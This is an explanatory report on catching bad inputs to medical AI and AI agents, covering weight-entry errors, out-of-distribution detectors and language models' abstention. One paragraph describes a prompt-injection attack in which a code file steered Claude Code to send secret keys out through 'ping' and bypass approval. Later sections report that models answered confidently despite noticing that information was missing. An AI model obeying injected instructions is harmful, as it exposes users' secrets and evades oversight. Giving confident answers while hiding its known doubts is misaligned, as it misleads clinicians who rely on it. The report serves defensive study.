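# Catching bad inputs to AI systems: in the model or in the pipeline around it

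## What is a bad input, and where can it be caught?

The inputs to an AI system can include scans, laboratory results, web pages and replies from other programs. A bad input is one the system should not treat as normal because it is corrupt, missing, wrong, outside the system's intended use or hostile. Anomaly detection is the general name for methods that flag inputs likely to be bad. Designers can rely on the model to detect these inputs, or they can build checks into the pipeline around it, meaning the software and people that carry data to the model and pass on its output. Hospitals face this choice when they install AI, as do the builders of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks.

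### A child's weight

A five-year-old who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg) arrives at an emergency department, and the triage nurse types 44 into a field that holds kilograms. An AI model that drafts medication orders applies a dose of 15 mg/kg to the recorded weight. Its arithmetic is correct, but it proposes 660 mg when the right dose is 300 mg. If the drug is intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol), 15 mg/kg is also the largest single dose that the Drugs.com page *Acetaminophen Dosage* gives for patients under 50 kg, so the child would receive 2.2 times the maximum.

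In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Medication Errors* (2009), a resident ordering a seizure drug entered the patient's weight as 44, in pounds, where the system expected 20, in kilograms, and the patient received a toxic overdose. Of the 479 wrong-weight reports in that review, 129 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms, and 322 of the 479 errors reached the patient. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) found the same confusion in 300 of 1,291 later reports. One patient who weighed 55.7 pounds was recorded as weighing 55.7 kg, received 1,100 mg of phenobarbital instead of 505 mg, and ended up on a ventilator. Both reviews show how weight errors happen, but they don't measure how often because they count only reported errors.

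A weight of 44 kg is ordinary for an eleven-year-old but well above the usual range for a four- or five-year-old. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the median weight of American four- and five-year-olds as 19.5 kg for boys and 18.3 kg for girls, with the 95th percentile below 29 kg for both. At ages ten and eleven the medians are 40.5 and 43.2 kg. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) uses the term contextual anomaly for a value that can only be judged in context, and point anomaly for one that is odd in any context, such as a weight of 4,000 kg. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) adds that the analyst has to specify the context beforehand. Here the context is the child's age, so a check that doesn't receive it cannot catch the error.

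In a second version of the case, the nurse has the wrong record open and enters 24 kg, the weight of another five-year-old. Clinicians are familiar with such slips. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent described clicking on a patient's name and then realising that the previous patient's record was still on the screen. The model proposes 360 mg, a fifth too much. This overdose is smaller than in the first version, but nothing in the record shows that the weight is wrong. The unit is right, the number is normal for the child's age, and this is the child's first visit, so the hospital has no earlier weight to compare it with. To catch the error, someone has to weigh the child again or ask a parent who knows the weight.

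### Five kinds of bad input

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, lists four kinds of anomalous input: data far from the training data, very noisy data, missing data and adversarial data. It presents the list as incomplete, and the other child's weight fits none of the four. Sorting inputs into five kinds, by where the evidence of the fault lies, covers more cases.

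A corrupt or missing input can usually be detected from the input itself. In 45 of the 479 Pennsylvania reports, staff had no weight or did not use one. An agent has the same problem when a tool call fails and returns nothing, or when a form arrives half empty. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) tests an agent on clinical forms, some of which lack a provider's phone number, a subscriber's date of birth or a collection date. The agent should withhold such a form and report the specific problem. Filling the gap with a zero or an average without reporting it is dangerous, because the next component then receives a number that looks valid but is false.

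Both versions of the weight are well-formed but false inputs. Diagnosis codes can be too. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) describes codes for high blood pressure that reflect billing or convenience more than a doctor's judgement, but pass standard quality checks because they are valid and consistent. Repeating a measurement does not always reveal the error. Bailey and colleagues report that a nurse weighed a patient twice, got 62 kg both times, and later found that the scale was off by 10 kg. *AutoOnboarder* gives an example for an agent, a form that lists a parent born after the patient. Each birth date is fine alone, so the agent has to compare them to find the contradiction.

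An accurate input can still be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the model's training data. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes three medical versions: an unrelated image, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model; a badly prepared one, such as a blurred image or a side view; and a good image of a disease absent from the training set. A radiologist might read that last image without trouble. The problem is the mismatch between input and model, so the same image can be bad for one model and fine for another. Agents can have the same problem with language. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), safety classifiers trained on English miss Hindi, and miss Hindi-English mixtures in Latin script altogether.

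Intended use is a different boundary because a person sets it. A hospital might send a child's X-ray to a tool that its manufacturer offers for adults only, or a customer might ask a refund agent about drug interactions. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD detection as flagging inputs outside the system's operational domain, which merges this boundary with unfamiliarity. But an input can be outside the intended use and still be familiar to the model. The X-ray tool's training data may have included many children, and the refund agent's language model was certainly trained on text about drugs, so the answers might sound competent.

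Hostile inputs come from someone who wants them to get through. In medicine, the standard example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For agents, it is prompt injection, in which instructions meant to redirect the agent are hidden in data it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a code file contained instructions to read secret keys and send them out through the network command "ping". The product required human approval before many such commands, but not before ping. An attacker can also keep trying until something works, so a detector's score on a fixed test set is a weak guide to its performance against hostile inputs.

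### The path from source to action

Each of these inputs passes through several stages before it does harm. The table follows the child's weight and an agent's data through those stages. In the agent's column, the scaffold is the code around a language model that supplies its inputs, runs its tools and limits its actions.

| Point on the path | The child's weight | An agent's data | What could stop a bad input here |
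|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The child stands on a scale | A website or database holds the data | A scale that shows only kilograms; a list of trusted sources |
| Entry | The nurse types the number | A tool returns a result | A warning at the keyboard; a check for errors and blanks |
| Hand-over to the model | The record passes the weight on | The scaffold adds the result to the prompt | An input gate, which an input must pass before the model processes it |
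| Model | The model works out a dose | The model reads the text and plans a step | The model declines to answer or asks for better information (abstention) |
| Output | A doctor and a pharmacist see 660 mg | The scaffold receives a proposed action | A dose limit; a permission rule; human approval |
| Action | A nurse gives the drug | The tool runs | A bedside check; a sandbox that confines the tool |
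| Afterwards | A parent reads the paperwork | Someone reads the logs | A corrected dose; a reversed transaction |

*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a real error that was caught only after the patient had gone home. A triage nurse entered a toddler's weight as 25 kg instead of 25 pounds. Two doctors then prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day, about double the right dose, and the child was sent home. The next evening the mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers and telephoned. The toddler had taken four of the large doses and had only mild diarrhoea. Bokser thinks the doctors trusted the computer's arithmetic and probably never looked at the weight it used. A pharmacy would have been little help, since it would probably have received the same wrong weight from the ordering system. Checks that rely on the same record are not fully independent,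 because an error in that record can get past all of them.

Whether a bad input is caught also depends on when it is checked. Bailey and colleagues describe a nurse who mistakenly changed a premature infant's weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute. The pharmacy still dispensed potassium for a 6 kg baby, staff completed a double check before giving it, and the infant's heart slowed so much that they had to resuscitate. A check can also come too early. *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) reports more than 250 tenfold dosing errors over five years at one children's hospital. Pharmacists intercepted nearly half, but more than a third arose at the bedside, after the pharmacists' work was over.

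An agent may go through this path dozens of times in one task, because every tool result is a new input. The later rows also matter more for agents because they take actions. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes filters on what passes between user and model from controls between the model's proposed action and its execution. In the Claude Code attack, blocking "ping" would have stopped the keys from leaving by that route even if every earlier check had passed the file.

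### Model level and system level

Model-level detection relies on the working model's own behaviour or internal features, while system-level detection relies on checks outside that model, made by rules, separate models or people. The distinction depends on the basis of the judgement, regardless of who wrote the check or whether it ships in the same product. If the dosing model's output flags 44 kg as implausible at age five and requests a new weight, that is model-level detection. If a rule compares weight with age before the model runs, that is system-level detection. A prompt instructing the model to check for missing values is also model-level, even though an engineer writes it, because detection still depends on the model's behaviour.

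Some detectors for medical images work at the model level and others at the system level. Cao and colleagues test both kinds. Some of the detectors they test set a threshold on the working classifier's confidence or use the features it computes from an image. These are model-level detectors even when they run as separate programs, because retraining the classifier would change their outputs. Others are autoencoders, separate networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal images and tend to rebuild strange ones badly. These count as system-level detectors because they don't depend on the classifier.

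A second language model that screens inputs also counts as system-level, for the same reason. *SafePro* (2026) evaluates two of these "safeguard models", gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, both small models trained specifically to spot unsafe requests. However, *AI Safety* (2026) classes independent supervisory models as model-level safety, so results labeled model-level in different papers may not be comparable.

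A second call to the working model, with a prompt that asks it to act as judge, is a borderline case. It counts as system level because it happens outside the working run. *SafePro* found that the large models behind agents, when used as judges, identified unsafe instructions much more accurately than safeguard models did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a judge model shares the biases of the model it judges, and a copy presumably shares all of them. Many products combine the levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing use of safety-trained models together with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

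### Measuring a detector

Two numbers describe how well a detector works at either level:

- sensitivity = bad inputs flagged ÷ all bad inputs
- false-alarm rate = good inputs flagged ÷ all good inputs

Suppose 10,000 recorded weights include 100 bad ones, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 bad weights and 495 good ones, so staff have 585 alarms to check, about 85% of them false, and ten bad weights still get through. A stricter threshold would catch more bad weights but also raise more false alarms. An alarm at the 95th percentile of weight for age would, by definition, go off for one correctly weighed child in twenty. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes this problem at a children's hospital where many patients really were very light because of chronic illness and others were obese. The system's designers wanted weight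 alerts for "a culture that thinks in pounds but doses in kilograms", but had to keep them few enough that doctors would still read them.

A single figure for sensitivity can mislead when there are several kinds of bad input. A detector might catch every weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms but miss every weight taken from another child's record. Its overall sensitivity would depend mostly on how many of each error the testers included.

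Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the inputs a deployed model receives. It is a change in the stream as a whole, so each input can still look normal. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* calls single bad inputs "hard failure" triggers and drift a "soft failure", because drift usually degrades performance slowly. In its notation, the training data follow a distribution P_s(X), current inputs follow P_t(X), and drift means that P_t(X) moves away from P_s(X). If a worn scale adds one kilogram to every child, each weight still looks plausible and only the average reveals the fault. Drift also changes how often a detector is wrong. If a clinic starts to see heavier children, the same threshold will produce more false alarms.

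### Detecting, acting and being accountable

Which component detects a bad input, which component acts on it and who is accountable are separate questions. One case from Bailey and colleagues shows that a bad input can be detected without being stopped. A pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field, which changed an order for the blood thinner heparin from 12 units per kilogram per hour to 72. The pharmacist overrode the software's dose alert. The infusion pump raised another alert, and the nurse programmed the pump by hand. The patient received more than 5,000 units in an hour instead of 1,000. Better detection would not have prevented the overdose, because both systems had already flagged the dose.

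A system can also prevent harm from a bad input without detecting it. For example, a sandbox that blocks all outside connections stops a hijacked agent from sending data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits on its actions, whatever caused them.

Detecting or correcting a bad input does not make someone accountable for it. Corso and colleagues assign accountability to organisations and treat it separately from the model's properties and engineering safeguards. In Bokser's case, the mother detected the error and the resident on duty corrected the dose, but auditing the hospital's records was never the mother's job.

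## How well can statistical detectors tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Suppose a routing error sends a wrist X-ray to a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The model has no output for "not a chest". It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

- p_k = exp(f_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(f_j), where f_k is the logit for class k

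The three probabilities always add up to 1, so the network must give the wrist some diagnosis. That diagnosis may be confident, because training teaches the network to separate the three classes from each other, not to separate chests from everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog a truck if some of the dog's features match those that distinguish trucks from cars.

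Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of unfamiliarity in the model's outputs and internal features. Most of these detectors are post-hoc, so developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images, many of them variants of the first three methods below.

### Four ways to score an input

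Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest detector in 2016. It flags an input if the model's largest softmax probability is low. This works only if unfamiliar inputs make the model less confident.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

- E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i ÷ T), where T is a constant, set to 1 here

Suppose the chest model produces logits of 7, 4 and 3 for a real chest X-ray, and 3, 0 and −1 for the wrist X-ray. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both images, so the top probability is 93.6% for both. The energy is −7.07 for the chest and −3.07 for the wrist, so a threshold of −5 would pass the chest X-ray and flag the wrist X-ray. These logits are invented, though, and a wrist X-ray could also produce large ones.

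The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018) works one step earlier, on the features, the list of numbers to which the network reduces an image before it computes logits. From the training data, the detector estimates the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. A new image with features φ(x) then gets the distance to the nearest class:

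- D(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations on features that vary little across the training images. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image two units from the average on only the first feature scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1, while an image two units from the average on only the second scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. The hope is that its members agree on inputs like the training data and disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues write the total uncertainty as a sum of two parts:

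- entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

If two ensemble members assign pneumonia probabilities of 90% and 10%, their average is 50%, the same as if both assigned 50%. The total uncertainty is one bit in both cases. Disagreement between the members accounts for 0.53 bits of it in the first case and none in the second, where the image is ambiguous to both members.

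All four are model-level detectors, counting an ensemble's members as copies of the working model.

### What OpenMIBOOD found

OpenMIBOOD has three benchmarks, each built around its own classifier. In MIDOG, the classifier labels small crops of stained tissue as dividing cells, lookalikes or neither. In PhaKIR, it names the instrument visible in a video frame of gallbladder surgery. In OASIS-3, it separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people with normal cognition.

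The benchmarks contain 14 datasets, and Gutbrod and colleagues distinguish three degrees of unfamiliarity in them. Covariate-shifted images show the same classes but look different, for example because of another scanner or smoke in the surgical video. Near-OOD images resemble the training data but show different content, such as another tumour type, other instruments or a brain damaged by a stroke. Far-OOD images come from another medical field or another part of the body, such as cataract surgery or an MRI of the heart.

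The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, guessing scores 50%, and a score below 50% means the detector tends to rate familiar images as more suspicious. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD results for seven of the 24 methods.

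| Detector | MIDOG near / far | PhaKIR near / far | OASIS-3 near / far | Average near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns (Mahalanobis, all layers) | 91.8 / 100 | 97.1 / 98.5 | 99.5 / 100 | 96.1 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 62.7 / 84.8 | 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.4 / 100 | 80.7 |
| Residual (features) | 65.8 / 92.4 | 77.0 / 57.3 | 96.7 / 100 | 79.8 |
| MDS (Mahalanobis, one layer) | 63.2 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.2 / 100 | 78.6 |
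| Maximum softmax | 55.9 / 80.9 | 50.2 / 32.5 | 53.5 / 78.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 / 84.5 | 40.2 / 34.3 | 49.4 / 69.7 | 48.8 |
| DICE (energy after removing minor weights) | 54.2 / 79.1 | 53.3 / 22.7 | 26.1 / 23.7 | 44.5 |

Maximum softmax and energy did about as well as guessing on near-OOD images. The benchmark doesn't include an ensemble, but it does include dropout, which combines repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. Dropout averaged only 53.0. Feature-based methods did much better, though still not well. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, ViM misclassified an average of 49% of the other group.

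A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the PhaKIR classifier labelled a familiar image "grasper", its average confidence was 79%. When it gave that label to frames from robotic surgery on pigs, where the instruments were different, its average confidence was 94%. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of these frames clustered near the grasper class. The classifier apparently uses that label for instruments that fit no other class.

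Gutbrod and colleagues caution that the winning result, from MDSEns, may be misleading. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. In MIDOG, it scored 99.0 on a tumour type from another species, scanned on different equipment at another institution. It scored only 71.5 on a different tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data, so much of its success seems to come from recognising the equipment. The method also needs examples of unfamiliar images to set its layer weights. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that these weights changed greatly with the examples chosen. A hospital that tuned the method on one kind of fault might therefore weaken it against another.

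Far-OOD images were sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. In PhaKIR, ViM's score fell from 81.1 on near-OOD images to 55.3 on far-OOD images. "Near" and "far" describe where the images come from, and the network can still compute features for an image from another field of medicine that are close to those of a training class.

Methods based on probabilities or logits did better on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while feature-based methods did better on the medical benchmarks. ViM came closest to working on both, scoring 72.1 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images may have more compact features because they vary less and fall into fewer classes, but they don't settle the cause. Krumpl and colleagues also found that success on photographs did not reliably predict success on medical and industrial images. Their own detector, PRISM, had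 the best average across all three domains. It merges features from several depths of the network before scoring them and needs no examples of unfamiliar images.

### Better features and known outliers

*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) uses features from a general-purpose vision network not retrained on medical images. Its detector compresses and reconstructs these features, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. On the MIDOG data, it scored nearly 100 on far-OOD images and 83.4 on near-OOD ones. A Mahalanobis detector on the same features scored 83.8 on the near-OOD images, compared with 63.2 for the one in OpenMIBOOD. The two Mahalanobis methods differ in detail, but much of the gain probably comes from the features, because training on a wide range of images can teach a network distinctions that aren't needed to sort cells into three classes.

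MaRS also separated children's chest X-rays from adults' with an AUROC of 94.0, which could help a tool meant only for adults. But it scored 59.2, the best of the nine methods tested, when the familiar images were skin lesions from one broad group and the unfamiliar ones were from another. The training set had only 1,535 images.

These differences make a detector's reported accuracy hard to interpret without knowing how the detector was tested. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, made up of photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The test had no brain CT scans or corrupted MRI slices, which would be harder to tell apart from valid brain MRI scans.

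Showing the detector examples of likely faults can help with hard cases. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, built a detector called RF-Deep for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The model outlined at least one "tumour" on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans, although none of them came from lung cancer datasets. RF-Deep uses these false outlines as a guide to where to look:

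1. The tumour model processes the scan and outlines what it identifies as tumour.
2. RF-Deep cuts out four blocks of the scan around the outlined regions.
3. It collects features for each block from five stages of the tumour model.
4. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, estimates how likely each block is to come from an unfamiliar scan.
5. RF-Deep averages the four estimates to get a score for the scan.

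RF-Deep's random forest learns from lung-cancer scans and examples of unfamiliar scans. The test used 140 lung-cancer scans and 1,916 others. RF-Deep scored an AUROC of 95.8 on chest scans with blood clots in the lung and 93.3 on chest scans of patients without COVID-19. It scored 100 on abdominal scans of kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. A Mahalanobis detector that used the same features but did not train on unfamiliar scans scored 87.3 and 84.5 on the two chest datasets. Twenty scans of each kind were enough to train RF-Deep to an average AUROC above 90.

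These results assume that the developers know what kind of unfamiliar scan to expect. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also trained RF-Deep on three of the four unfamiliar datasets and tested it on the one left out. Its AUROC fell to 91.2 for the blood clot scans and 91.0 for the scans of COVID-negative patients. With the threshold at the standard 95% setting, the share of unfamiliar scans that it accepted as lung cancer rose from 15% to 26% for the blood clot scans and from 26% to 43% for the COVID-negative scans. Abdominal scans remained easy to detect even when RF-Deep was not trained on their dataset. RF-Deep is therefore good at catching scans of the wrong body part, but it could still miss a new chest disease fairly often.

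### Health records

Unfamiliar patients are also a problem for models that use tables of measurements instead of images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) used intensive-care records from Amsterdam and a model meant to predict death or readmission after discharge. The researchers treated patients on their last day in intensive care as familiar, then tested whether detectors could flag patients outside that group.

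The best detector was a normalizing flow, which learns how likely each combination of measurements is. Its AUROC was above 90% for patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, a disease absent from the training records. It also separated patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly. The records did not directly indicate which patients were on a ventilator, but the flow gave ventilated patients clearly higher scores. The flow does not use the working model, so it is a system-level detector. The study did not measure how well the model predicted outcomes for these groups.

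Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), found that existing detectors caught obvious out-of-distribution cases in tabular medical data but struggled with subtler shifts. It also found that predictions were worse for out-of-distribution patients in two applications, comparing intensive-care units and predicting falls. Such errors can make a hospital's intensive care look better or worse than it is, or lead staff to give fall-prevention measures to the wrong patients.

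### Limits in principle

A detector usually learns only from familiar data, yet it has to cope with unfamiliar data of any kind. Fang and colleagues asked in a 2022 conference paper whether any algorithm can learn to do this reliably. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis. Their definition of learnable considers an algorithm A that receives n familiar examples S and produces a classifier. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies, for every combination D of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given set:

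- expected value of [R_D(A(S)) − lowest possible R_D] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows

R_D is the average loss on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the lowest possible R_D is the best that any classifier of the allowed type could achieve. With enough familiar data, the detector's loss should get arbitrarily close to that minimum, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive later.

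Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs across every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. The obstacle is that the two kinds of data can overlap. For example, a hazy chest X-ray could come from an ordinary patient or from one with a disease absent from the training set. Whether to flag it depends on how common each source is, and a detector cannot learn that from familiar data. Even without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance.

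The same theory also shows that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that does not need one guarantee to cover all cases equally. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but they do not rule out a detector designed for a known hospital and a known set of faults.

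Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that maximum softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. The first two measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and the third measures whether the features are unusual. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 53.7%.

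To test how far better scoring could improve detection, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier with access to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of photographs. Actual detectors did worse, largely because they had no way to identify in advance which features would matter.

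The same objection applies to ensembles. As familiar training data accumulate, the plausible models converge and disagree less, even on inputs that none of them has learned to handle. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training the model to be uncertain about example outliers reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still belonged to known classes. RF-Deep avoids this loss of accuracy because it trains a separate random forest and leaves the tumour model unchanged.

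### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliarity

Defenders of these detectors can reply that a hospital needs to know whether the model will fail on an input, not where the input came from. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to models that outline the liver on scans. They generally counted a scan as OOD if the model's outline had a Dice score below 95%. Dice measures overlap with an expert's outline, from 0% for none to 100% for a perfect match. They report that distance-based detectors found these failures well after the features were compressed.

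An earlier liver model shows why this definition is attractive. Doctors found 96% of its outlines acceptable, but it did poorly on two images that showed things absent from its training data, fluid in the abdomen in one and a stent in the other. Warnings on those two scans would have been useful, but warnings on every scan from a new machine might only have taught doctors to ignore them.

Some of the results above look better by this standard. OpenMIBOOD treats images of bowel polyps as far-OOD for the PhaKIR classifier, which was more confident in "no instrument" on those images than on its own data. That answer is usually correct, because 990 of the 1,000 polyp images contain no surgical instrument. Much of the light smoke that detectors missed was away from the instruments, where it may not have affected the answer. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that their tumour model was about equally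 accurate across scanner makers and image settings, so flagging every change of scanner would have produced alarms with little benefit.

The reply also answers part of the objection from Li and colleagues, who found that photographs showing several objects made classifiers uncertain even when the photographs were familiar. Flagging such an image as unfamiliar is a mistake, but the flag may still correctly indicate that the model's single label is unreliable.

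The classifier that labelled unknown surgical instruments "grasper" was wrong and unusually confident, so maximum softmax also failed to predict its errors. RF-Deep did much better on false tumours, but it needed examples of similar scans. The health-record results support a link between unfamiliarity and error on average, but they do not show that a detector can identify the individual patients whose predictions are wrong, particularly when the shift is subtle.

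Predicting the model's failure also doesn't help catch an input that is familiar but false, such as the 24 kg weight from another child's record. An ensemble of dosing models would all give the same wrong dose. A detector should also pass a good chest X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name, because the image is the kind the model was built to read.

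## Do language models notice inputs that are wrong, missing or contradictory?

A language model that drafts medication orders can read the child's age, the nurse's note and the drug name as well as the weight, and its training text included a lot about how much children weigh. It might therefore flag 44 kg at age five even if nobody had written a rule comparing weight with age. It might even flag the 24 kg taken from another child's record, if the nurse's note includes the child's weight from last week, 20 kg.

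The strongest argument for relying on the model is that it could apply what it has learned to errors that nobody listed, whereas people who write rules have to foresee each error. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *When helpfulness backfires*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished model further) on 300 illogical requests about common drugs, each paired with a refusal. They then tried illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training set. The original model refused 12 of 100, and the fine-tuned one refused all 100. Refusals also rose for illogical requests about singers, writers and places.

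Even a model with the relevant knowledge can let a bad input through in three ways:

- **It does not detect the problem.** The dosing model calculates 660 mg, and nothing in its reasoning or its output concerns the weight.
- **It detects the problem but does not report it.** Its reasoning includes a remark that 44 kg is high for a five-year-old, but the order it passes on does not.
- **It reports the problem but answers anyway.** The order is for 660 mg, with a comment that someone should check the weight.

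More medical knowledge might help a model that misses the problem, but not one that has already found it. A comment on the order is useful if a pharmacist reads it, but it is lost if the next program extracts only the dose.

### Missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer as posed. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rested on false premises or had no known answer. The researchers created some of these questions by deleting everything except the final question from maths and science problems. A response counted as abstention if the model declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model graded the responses,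 with 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample.

Models declined to answer nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but did so for almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical set. Larger versions of Llama, Meta's open model, did hardly better than small ones.

Training models to reason step by step before answering made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The researchers suspect that the reward used in training is the cause. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so abstaining never scores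 higher than guessing.

The reasoning models often noticed the problem and expressed doubt in their written reasoning, but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain explicitly. A program that scans the reasoning for doubt might help. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader read the reasoning, it produced more false alarms, particularly for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

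AbstentionBench tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent paper, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), removed the correct answers from multiple-choice questions and counted how often eleven models chose a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every set, but it still chose a wrong answer on 54% of the unanswerable questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with images, and on 17% of those in QuALITY, a reading test. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions in every set.

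### False details and false premises

A false detail is harder to spot than a gap, because the input looks complete. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*). The models elaborated on the invented detail 66% of the time on average, and 44% of the time with a prompt designed to reduce such errors. The prompt lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, made no significant difference.

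Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5. Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. Adding a single warning prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%.

The results are good evidence that models go along with false details, but a hospital can't use the percentages to predict how many wrong weights a model would catch. No nurse would type an invented laboratory test by accident. Such a test should be easier to catch than a wrong weight because the term doesn't exist in medicine. But it could also be harder, because a model might take the unfamiliar name for a new test. The model would have no similar reason to accept a weight of 44 kg for a five-year-old.

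Chen and colleagues gave models illogical requests that contradicted facts the models could already reproduce. One example asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in earlier tests, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests that treated one drug as two.

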